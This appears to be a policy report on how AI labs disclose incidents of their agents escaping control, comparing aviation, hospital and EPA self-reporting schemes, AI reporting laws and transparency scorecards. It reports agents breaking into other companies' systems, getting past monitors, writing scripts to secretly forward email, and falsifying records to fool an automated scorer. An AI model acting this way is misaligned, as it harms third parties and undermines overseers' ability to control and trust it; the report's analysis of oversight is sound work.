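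The framework still leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. OpenAI also warned that the first six reports did not show the full range or severity of the incidents the rules cover. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not have covered the wiki episode.

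### The cases nobody has published

Late in September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had got past monitors and guardrails. Mother Jones notes that most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. Many may be trivial, such as an agent trying a web address it could not open, but outsiders cannot tell which are serious.

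The size of the backlog suggests that exposure rarely threatens a lab. Suppose the two labs are reviewing 20,000 cases and outsiders have exposed five. If every case had the same chance of exposure, *p* would be 1 in 4,000. In the simple disclosure model, getting caught would then have to harm a lab more than 4,000 times as much as disclosing for fear of exposure alone to make it publish. The chances are not equal, since outsiders can notice a break-in but not misbehaviour inside a training run. So the threat of exposure gives labs a strong reason to disclose break-ins but hardly any to disclose the behaviour in training that may lead to them.

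On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It did not consider these interactions breaches. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four further cases from October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened, so the first six reports had evidently not included the worst cases.

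Disclosure came faster in November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI published the case on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened, and said it was unsure of the cause. It did so although nothing had gone wrong outside the company and nobody else had exposed the case, so the framework seems to have worked as intended.

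Labs will not always be the first to know about an incident. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the limits of their tests. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs a well-known mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, a research firm, had told them to obtain answers to problems that did not exist and never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch noticed the activity and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff, which received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The press reported the case 27 days after it began, citing material that both organisations had published. A reporting framework inside Google would probably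 not have caught the incident, because Google wasn't running the agents.

Incomplete disclosure also makes people suspect AI when it is not involved. After outages at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US homeland security secretary, who was almost certain that the outages were not cyberattacks, still passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary technical faults, including a software bug and a router installation.

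### Pauses, investigations and a lawsuit

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype and models derived from it. It delayed its largest training runs, restricted internet access in its research systems and put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. In September it paused training of its most capable models, the second such pause since July according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic tightened its test environments and set conditions that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

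Criticism was only one reason for these expensive steps, since OpenAI had to regain control of its own infrastructure anyway. Public attention probably had more effect on what OpenAI told people about the fixes than on the fixes themselves.

Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks in October with witnesses from the labs. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, though that investigation may not have started with the break-ins.

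On 16 November California sued OpenAI. According to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that the company knew its safeguards were weak and overlooked earlier warnings that agents were escaping. The state also says that, in an internal investigation, OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 cases in which agents acted outside their limits. OpenAI had published ten reports in September and October. If those ten are among the 80, the public had heard of one case in eight. An OpenAI spokesman pointed to the company's new safeguards and published reports, and objected that the state had singled out OpenAI for risks the whole industry faces.

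### Whether volunteering helped

If critics reward openness, Anthropic and Meta should have been criticized less than OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did fare better than OpenAI. California sued OpenAI and not Anthropic, and the attack on Hugging Face has drawn far more anger than Claude's break-ins at other companies. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on that attack, while the agents in each of Anthropic's incidents worked alone. OpenAI had also missed several warnings. A state would therefore have had more reason to sue OpenAI than Anthropic even if OpenAI had disclosed everything first.

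Anthropic got little visible credit for volunteering its failures. Freedman and Hadfield praised Anthropic and OpenAI in the same sentence for coming forward, although Hugging Face had published five days before OpenAI did. They wrote that the public knew about the failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, which was true of Anthropic's failures but not of the attack on Hugging Face. The trade commission is investigating both companies. A manager at Anthropic could reasonably conclude that people had hardly noticed the difference between its disclosure and OpenAI's.

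Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report, but California's suit was against OpenAI, so exposure by others does not always bring the harshest treatment. The seriousness of the harm and the number of incidents seem to explain the official response better than who disclosed the incidents first.

OpenAI's cases allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because the company is the same each time. Coverage of the wiki story focused on OpenAI's decision to stay silent. When the company volunteered six cases less than two weeks later, headlines still called the agents rogue, but *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) put the openness first. By October, coverage focused on how long OpenAI had taken to disclose. Journalists gave the company some credit for coming forward but withdrew it when the cases were old. The volunteered cases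 were also less dramatic than the Hugging Face incident, which may explain some of the gentler tone.

OpenAI kept publishing despite the reaction to its September reports. It released worse cases in October and disclosed the email scripts two days after California sued. It may have come to value openness, but investigators could also now demand its records. That made silence riskier than it had been in the spring, when OpenAI decided it didn't need to tell anyone about the wiki.

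## Protected reporting and legal duties to report

Aviation, medicine and environmental regulation have long-established ways of learning about failures. These fields set rules in advance for what will happen to people who report, so their reporting depends less on the public's mood than AI labs' voluntary disclosures do.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation revealed how little information different parts of aviation shared. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting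 up a reporting programme.

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so few pilots would want to tell it about their own mistakes. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, to receive their reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a website for pilots.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else who notices a hazard can report it to NASA. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can fill in a form with her name and contact details on one strip. NASA's staff can use the strip to contact her with questions. They then stamp it with the date and return it to her without keeping a copy, so she has proof that she reported and NASA no longer has her name. The staff also remove other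 details that might identify anyone, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and publish what they learn.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish people. It may still learn of the mistake another way, such as from radar, and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was accidental, she has had no other violation on record for five years, and she sent her report within 10 days of when she knew or should have known about the violation.

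The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that suggest a pilot is not competent to fly. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it, with the reporter's name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. NASA sends reports of accidents, also with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to an old count from Boldmethod, and the FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. These facts show that people in aviation trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reported near collisions may only mean that more pilots are filing reports. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity is the vital part of the design. Immunity clearly matters to pilots, since AOPA says they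 often file to qualify for it.

### Hospitals that admit errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors instead of waiting for them to sue. Its staff investigate an injury and explain to the patient what happened. They apologise and offer compensation if the care was unreasonable. If they think it was reasonable, they say so and are prepared to defend it in court. The hospital gets no immunity and still pays for its mistakes, but it pays sooner and spends less on lawyers.

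Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied claims from 1995 to 2007. After the disclosure program began, new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell 65%, and liability costs about 59%.

The programme may not have caused all of the improvement, because malpractice claims were also falling in other parts of Michigan late in the period. The health system employs its own doctors and insures itself, so one organisation can decide to admit an error and pay for it. Elsewhere, a hospital, a doctor and two insurers might have to agree. In 2018 Kachalia and other researchers published a study of four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes. Some improved on new claims and legal costs, and none did worse. Neither study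 measured whether the hospitals injured fewer patients.

The results suggest that lawyers who advise silence may overestimate the harm of admitting a mistake. But a patient usually knows that something went wrong, so the hospital was unlikely to keep the injury secret anyway. An AI lab can often keep quiet about a bug in its training code without anyone suspecting.

### Factories that report their own violations

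The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. To qualify under its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the agency or somebody else would have found it. The company must normally fix the problem within 60 days. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm don't qualify.

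The agency's fines usually combine the profit from breaking the rule with an amount for how serious the violation was. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the agency would add $100,000 for seriousness. The factory would normally pay $300,000. If it finds the violation through regular audits and meets the other conditions, it pays only the $200,000. If it finds the violation by luck, it gets 75% off the $100,000 and pays $225,000. Because the company still gives up the profit, it gains nothing by planning to break the rule and then confessing.

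*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly used the policy to report minor violations, often paperwork ones. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that factories were more likely to report themselves after recent enforcement action against them. The same researchers reported in 2011 that companies that confessed and promised to police themselves complied better afterward. The policy seems to help somewhat, but it works best when companies expect inspectors, and it may reveal little about the worst violations.

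### What would work for AI labs

A pilot files a report partly because the FAA might otherwise ground her. AI labs have had much less to fear from regulators, so a promise of leniency would give them less reason to report. The EPA's experience suggests that labs would report more if a regulator sometimes inspected them and reduced penalties for those that had already reported their own violations.

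NASA's separation from the FAA would also be useful to copy. California cites 80 or more losses of control against OpenAI, and these came from the company's own answer to the state's investigators, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, by the state's count, OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of them. The allegations are untested. The public learned something important from the investigation, but lawyers at other labs will have noticed that the state used OpenAI's answer against it, and may advise saying as little as possible.

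Anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular altitude error, but only a few labs run hundreds of agents on an unreleased model. If only six labs could have filed a report, a single technical detail may reveal which one did. NASA's method could still protect individual employees. An engineer who mistakenly left a test connected to the internet could tell an outside body without her manager learning who had reported it, and other labs could then check their own tests. On a team of three, though, the manager could probably guess who had made the report.

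Safety reports from AI labs would also be more commercially sensitive than those from airlines. A full account of a training failure may reveal how a lab trains its models, whereas a warning about a confusing runway approach gives rival airlines no commercial advantage. The body that receives the reports could keep the technical details confidential and send other labs only a warning and a test to run.

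Incidents are also harder to define in AI than in aviation, where a pilot either left her assigned altitude or didn't. An AI agent may try thousands of web addresses, and most of the attempts don't matter. A narrow definition would miss early warnings, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May 2026, but a broad one could give staff more reports than they can review. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were reviewing tens of thousands of cases that autumn.

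Finally, NASA can leave accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators have the legal power to examine wreckage and demand records. AI has no such board. METR has come closest, but it investigates only when a lab invites it.

### The legal duties

Lawmakers have so far relied more on orders than on immunity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes them report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

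- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, acting criminally without supervision or evading control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
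- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to elicit the deception

A California Senate press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, described the reporting duty as covering major cyberattacks and loss of control. The enacted definition is narrower, because most such events count only if they also hurt someone or cause enormous damage.

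New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. The state amended it after the governor signed it, largely to align it with California's law. KPMG (2026) compared the two laws before New York had settled its final text and found that both cover the same kinds of catastrophic conduct.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must report "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail.

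| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Does the public see it? | No, only a yearly anonymised summary | No, only a yearly report | No |
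| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The final law sets the ordinary deadline at 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although a committee analysis for the California Assembly described it as 15 days from the incident itself. Counting from discovery gives more time to labs that monitor their agents poorly. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in in August, so its report would not have been late even if the law had covered the incident.

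The code of practice sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm. A lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

For a lab with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. California fines only developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trains a large enough model has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to report.

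SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state, normally every three months. These summaries could matter more than the incident reports because they cover models the public has never seen. Since they are due on a regular schedule, staff also don't have to rush the work to meet a launch date.

A lab also may not punish staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, probably could not rely on this rule for those conversations, because METR is a private organisation.

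### An agent enters another company's system

Suppose a lab discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that one of its agents used a stolen password during an internal test to enter another company's server and copy customer data. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $2 million. The lab earns billions a year and sells its models in Europe.

In California, the lab can quickly rule out every part of the definition except deception, because nobody died or was injured and $2 million is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold. If the agent simply used a connection that somebody had left open, the lab has nothing to report. If the agent hid its actions from the lab's monitors, the lab must report by 16 February if it decides that the test wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour and that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

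New York's law raises much the same questions. If, on the day of the discovery, the lab concludes that the incident qualifies, it has until 4 February to report it.

In the EU, the lab first has to establish whether the rules cover the model. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission has said that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so lawyers could argue either way about an unreleased model. If the rules apply and the lab has signed the code, it must report a serious cybersecurity breach by 6 February. A lab that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay, and would have to judge whether copying the data was serious enough.

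These AI laws don't require the lab to tell the company whose server its agent entered. Data breach laws usually make the company that holds the data warn its customers, but that company can't warn them about a theft it doesn't know about. A law modelled on SB 53 would not have shortened Australia's 84-day wait to hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal. A lab listed on the US stock market, as Anthropic now is, must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding the incident is material to investors, but that rule concerns attacks on the lab's own systems.

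The attack on Hugging Face was much larger than this example, yet OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it in California. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

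A strict regulator could therefore have argued that OpenAI had a duty to report, since some agents had falsified their records and tried to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could have replied that a scorer is not a safety control, or that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. A lab that wants to stay silent can rely on such arguments privately, and nobody outside will know that the question came up.

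### What the states have received so far

The public doesn't know whether any lab has filed a critical incident report in California. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from public records requests. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, has a web page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

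The office's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks such reports. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none met the definition or a lab didn't report one that did. Specialists will probably work out which labs were involved if the summary describes even a few incidents in any detail.

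### Proposals for better reporting

Several proposals from 2025 deal with what a report should contain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out that public accounts often leave out an agent's reasoning and a record of its actions. They recommended that developers keep activity logs, documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Anthropic could not have found its old break-ins without such logs.

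Other proposals would draw on people outside the labs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) asks labs to promise not to sue or ban researchers who report flaws in good faith, and suggests a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. This resembles NASA's system, except that the reports would come from outside researchers instead of pilots. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the governor in June 2025, also backed a system for reporting adverse events (Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*).

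The break-ins of 2026 shifted attention to which incidents a law should cover. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first AI safety bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

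OpenAI wanted the law to cover only conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably exclude the notes that agents left each other inside OpenAI and the takeover of the German wiki, where anyone could edit the pages. This legal duty would be narrower than the voluntary framework OpenAI published a few weeks later.

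In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which convened experts to recommend stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) says their task included widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, as happened at Hugging Face. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says some of the other ideas, such as a way to shut models down in an emergency, came from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

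The recommendations appeared in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want labs to report more kinds of incident, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the example of 1 February, the report would be due on 3 February. A lab can't learn much about a break-in within two days, so early reports would contain mistakes. SB 53 already lets labs amend their reports, and the state should expect frequent amendments.

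The experts also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and suggested that the state might assign auditors to labs instead of letting labs choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would have to give the state their unredacted findings. The emergency office would investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance. It would act somewhat like a public accident investigator for AI, but only in the few cases serious enough to justify a shutdown.

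None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license independent organisations to check whether labs' safety measures keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Freedman and Hadfield argue that licensing would create a market for this expertise and help insurers price AI risks. Both have a stake in the idea. Freedman runs a group that campaigns for independent verification, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised California.

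### Whether Washington will override the states

No federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents when Newsom issued his order in September, and by the end of November Congress had neither passed one nor overridden the states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Jacobs reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz promised to try again to pass the ban and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic".

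In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court, find an agency with the legal authority to act, or persuade Congress.

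Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state rules on incident reports, though Amodei later said states should be free to go further than federal law. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser, noted in August that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

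Under SB 53, if the federal government creates a reporting rule at least as strict, the emergency office can let labs follow that rule instead of filing the same report twice. SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress barred the states from requiring reports and created no duty of its own, no AI law would require labs to report an agent's break-in to anyone in the United States, though they would still have to report it to the EU in some cases.

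## How critics can reward disclosure and penalise silence

The reporting laws cover only the most serious incidents, so whether a lab gains or loses by admitting other failures still depends largely on its critics. The most systematic critics publish scorecards, and they have to decide how to score a missing answer. People on social media seldom consider how to judge a lab's silence.

### What scorecards do with missing answers

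University researchers have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023, with the stated aim of encouraging companies to share more about how they develop and deploy their models (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). For each of 100 indicators, a company gets one point if it has published enough information and zero if it hasn't.

A company that ran a safety test and hid the result therefore gets the same zero as a company that never ran it. This spares the researchers from guessing and penalises silence. But the score measures only openness. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses major security incidents involving its model, and a company can earn that point however serious the incident was.

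*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also gave companies credit for admitting some gaps. A company that trained its model on a cloud provider's computers may not know how much energy the training used, but it can now get the point by saying so and naming the provider.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices and openness for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The evidence ran to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect its agents' later attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

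The experts could decide for themselves how to treat missing evidence, and they disagreed. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The institute admits it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

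To fill the gaps, the institute sends each company a questionnaire. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it a "win for transparency" that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five of nine answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering is one of ten indicators in one of the index's six areas. The experts don't have to weight every indicator equally, but if they did, refusing would directly lower a company's grade by at most a sixtieth of the top grade, or about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. A loss that small wouldn't deter a company with something embarrassing to hide from refusing.

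Refusing to take part can keep a company out of the table. The transparency researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined and got no score. The researchers scored xAI and the image company Midjourney without their cooperation, and both came last with 14 points each. If scorecards leave out companies that refuse, other companies have a reason to refuse too.

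### Why transparency scores fell

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Stanford HAI reported that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had scored both companies before, so the prospect of a bad score evidently did not keep them transparent.

Part of Meta's fall comes from stricter scoring. The researchers left only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others harder to meet. But the new indicators applied to every company, and Amazon lost only 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. If the new indicators cost Meta about 4 points, the average for those three, the other 25 or so points it lost reflect what Meta itself did. This is a rough estimate, because the new indicators may suit some companies better than others. Meta did publish less, though, releasing its Llama 4 model without a technical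 report.

Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. In 2024, companies filed reports for the index and could include information they hadn't published before. Mistral didn't file one in 2025, so the researchers searched for its public information themselves. Some of its 37 lost points may therefore reflect the missing report. Anthropic didn't file a report either but lost only 5 points, perhaps because it already published more elsewhere.

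The index has sometimes made the companies it scores more open. In 2024 they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A year later, the number of companies filing reports had fallen from 14 to 7. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies try to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. It is unclear how open Meta would have been without the index, because the researchers have no scores for the companies they left out.

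### Three incidents against none

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some of this 55% rise may only reflect more reporting, as with pilots' reports to NASA. Similarly, when critics compare two labs, a higher incident count at one may partly reflect more reporting.

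Suppose lab A reports three break-ins by its agents in a year and lab B reports none. A simple count ranks B first. But suppose A searched 60% of its agents' records and B searched only 5%. If the rest of A's records are similar, A had about five break-ins in all. If B also had five, scattered at random through its records, the chance that its search missed every one is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. B's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its agents behave any better.

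A different score could give up to 10 points for searching and up to 10 for prompt, full reporting, then deduct 2 points for each incident. B gets no points for reporting because it has never explained how it searched.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 3 | 0 |
| Share of records searched | 60% | 5% |
| Points for searching | 6 | 0.5 |
| Points for reporting | 8 | 0 |
| Deduction for incidents | −6 | 0 |
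| Total | 8 | 0.5 |

A now wins easily, but only because the deduction is small. B would be ahead again if the deduction were more than 4.5 points per incident, and there is no obviously correct figure.

Labs could game either method. A lab can lower its count by not looking, by defining incidents narrowly or by reporting three related break-ins as one. It could raise its broader score by searching millions of records from agents that had no internet access, then claiming to have searched nearly everything. A reckless lab could also offset its failures by searching and reporting well. If it had six break-ins but searched every record and reported every break-in perfectly, it would score 10 + 10 − 12 = 8 points, the same as lab A.

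An outside reviewer who chooses which records to search can prevent the trick with harmless records. A simpler remedy works for the problem of the reckless lab, which is to publish the separate scores without a total. The Future of Life Institute does this in part. Its experts judge a company's incidents and its incident reporting under separate areas, but the institute then averages the areas into one grade.

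A lab can also quote whichever scorecard rates it best. *Silent Updates* (2026) rated nine companies on how well they tell users about changes to models already in use. OpenAI came first with 62% of the available points, but in the transparency index it came second to last among the six companies scored every year.

### Rules that critics have proposed

Most critics don't publish scorecards, but some have suggested rules that anyone could follow. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a site that rated labs on safety. When a forum writer argued that the world gets too little criticism of labs, Stein-Perlman replied that he wanted people to think of such work as "evaluation" more than "criticism". He said that criticism isn't good by default and that it often helps to notice what labs do well. An evaluator publishes good results as well as bad ones, so a lab has something to gain by showing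 its work.

Critics can also help by being specific, as Richard Ngo requested during the quarrel over Anthropic's silence. xAI could answer the complaint that Grok 4 had no system card by publishing one, whereas a complaint that it was reckless would have left it nothing as definite to do. Specific claims also expose critics' mistakes. Redwood's staff, for example, praised OpenAI for avoiding a training error that OpenAI later found in its own systems.

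Critics can hold quiet labs to the same standard as open ones by asking every lab the questions that one lab has already answered. After Anthropic published the share of training episodes in which its scoring system saw the model's reasoning, critics could have asked Google, Meta and xAI for the same figure and listed who declined to answer. In September 2026, a critic wrote on LessWrong that people were too lenient with labs. The critic thought OpenAI and Anthropic were more open than Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and asked the people who write scorecards to mark down labs that publish no safety framework or don't disclose incidents.

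It also helps to credit a lab for disclosing a failure and judge the failure separately. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which rates how much labs publish on whether overseers can monitor a model's reasoning, does this well. It counts OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra among the notable disclosures, although they showed a marked decline in monitorability. Its ratings are somewhat imprecise, because it defines only the top and bottom of its five-point scale.

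### When to ease off

The LessWrong post also listed steps that would justify treating labs less harshly. It ranked them by how strongly each would suggest that a lab was acting in good faith, and estimated the chance that at least one leading lab would take each step within a year.

| Step | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill to pause AI development within three years, if other countries agree | 1% |
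| Spend over 1% of training compute on drawing out models' full abilities in tests, and keep a sixfold safety margin in outside evaluations | 5% |
| Give up approval rights over outside evaluators' publications | 10% |
| Multiply its funding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, by more than 100 | 30% |
| Publish a post-mortem before a third party discovers the incident | 20% |
| Back a binding law against its commercial interests that it had publicly opposed | 40% |
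| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed federal law | 60% |

A lab's sacrifice is good evidence that it cares about safety if a lab that didn't care would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's leaders would put safety ahead of a launch. If 95% of such leaders and 90% of other leaders would publish a thoughtful essay about risk, publishing one raises the critic's estimate only to about 31%. If 40% of the safety-minded leaders but only 4% of the others would give up control over evaluators' reports, doing so raises the estimate from 30% to about 81%.

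The author's 20% estimate for an early post-mortem looks too low, though the author may have meant a fuller account than labs have given so far. Anthropic had already disclosed its first three break-ins in July, apparently before any outsider had, and OpenAI disclosed its agent's email scripts in November. An early post-mortem is the best item on the list for encouraging disclosure, because the lab might otherwise have kept the incident secret.

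Most of the other steps have nothing to do with any particular failure, so a lab could fix everything it had done wrong and still not qualify for gentler treatment. Critics should also say what would settle each complaint. For Anthropic's chain-of-thought error, that might be an automatic check like OpenAI's, with published results. Once Anthropic had provided that, critics could not fairly keep citing the old error as evidence that the company is careless now.

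### Friendly critics

Rules like these may give polite critics an excuse to go easy on their friends. The LessWrong author blames the field's leniency partly on social ties with lab staff. Stein-Perlman said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his site, though he admitted he heard from a biased sample. The forum writer who argued with him suspected that they liked it partly because it didn't threaten the labs' interests, and thought people in the field preferred detailed ratings to attacks on the labs' whole strategy.

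Fixed criteria leave less room for favouritism. For the transparency index, two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this, said it had settled the scores beforehand, and had a colleague review his contributions. A critic without a formal scorecard can at least ask whether they would write the same thing about a lab where they knew nobody.

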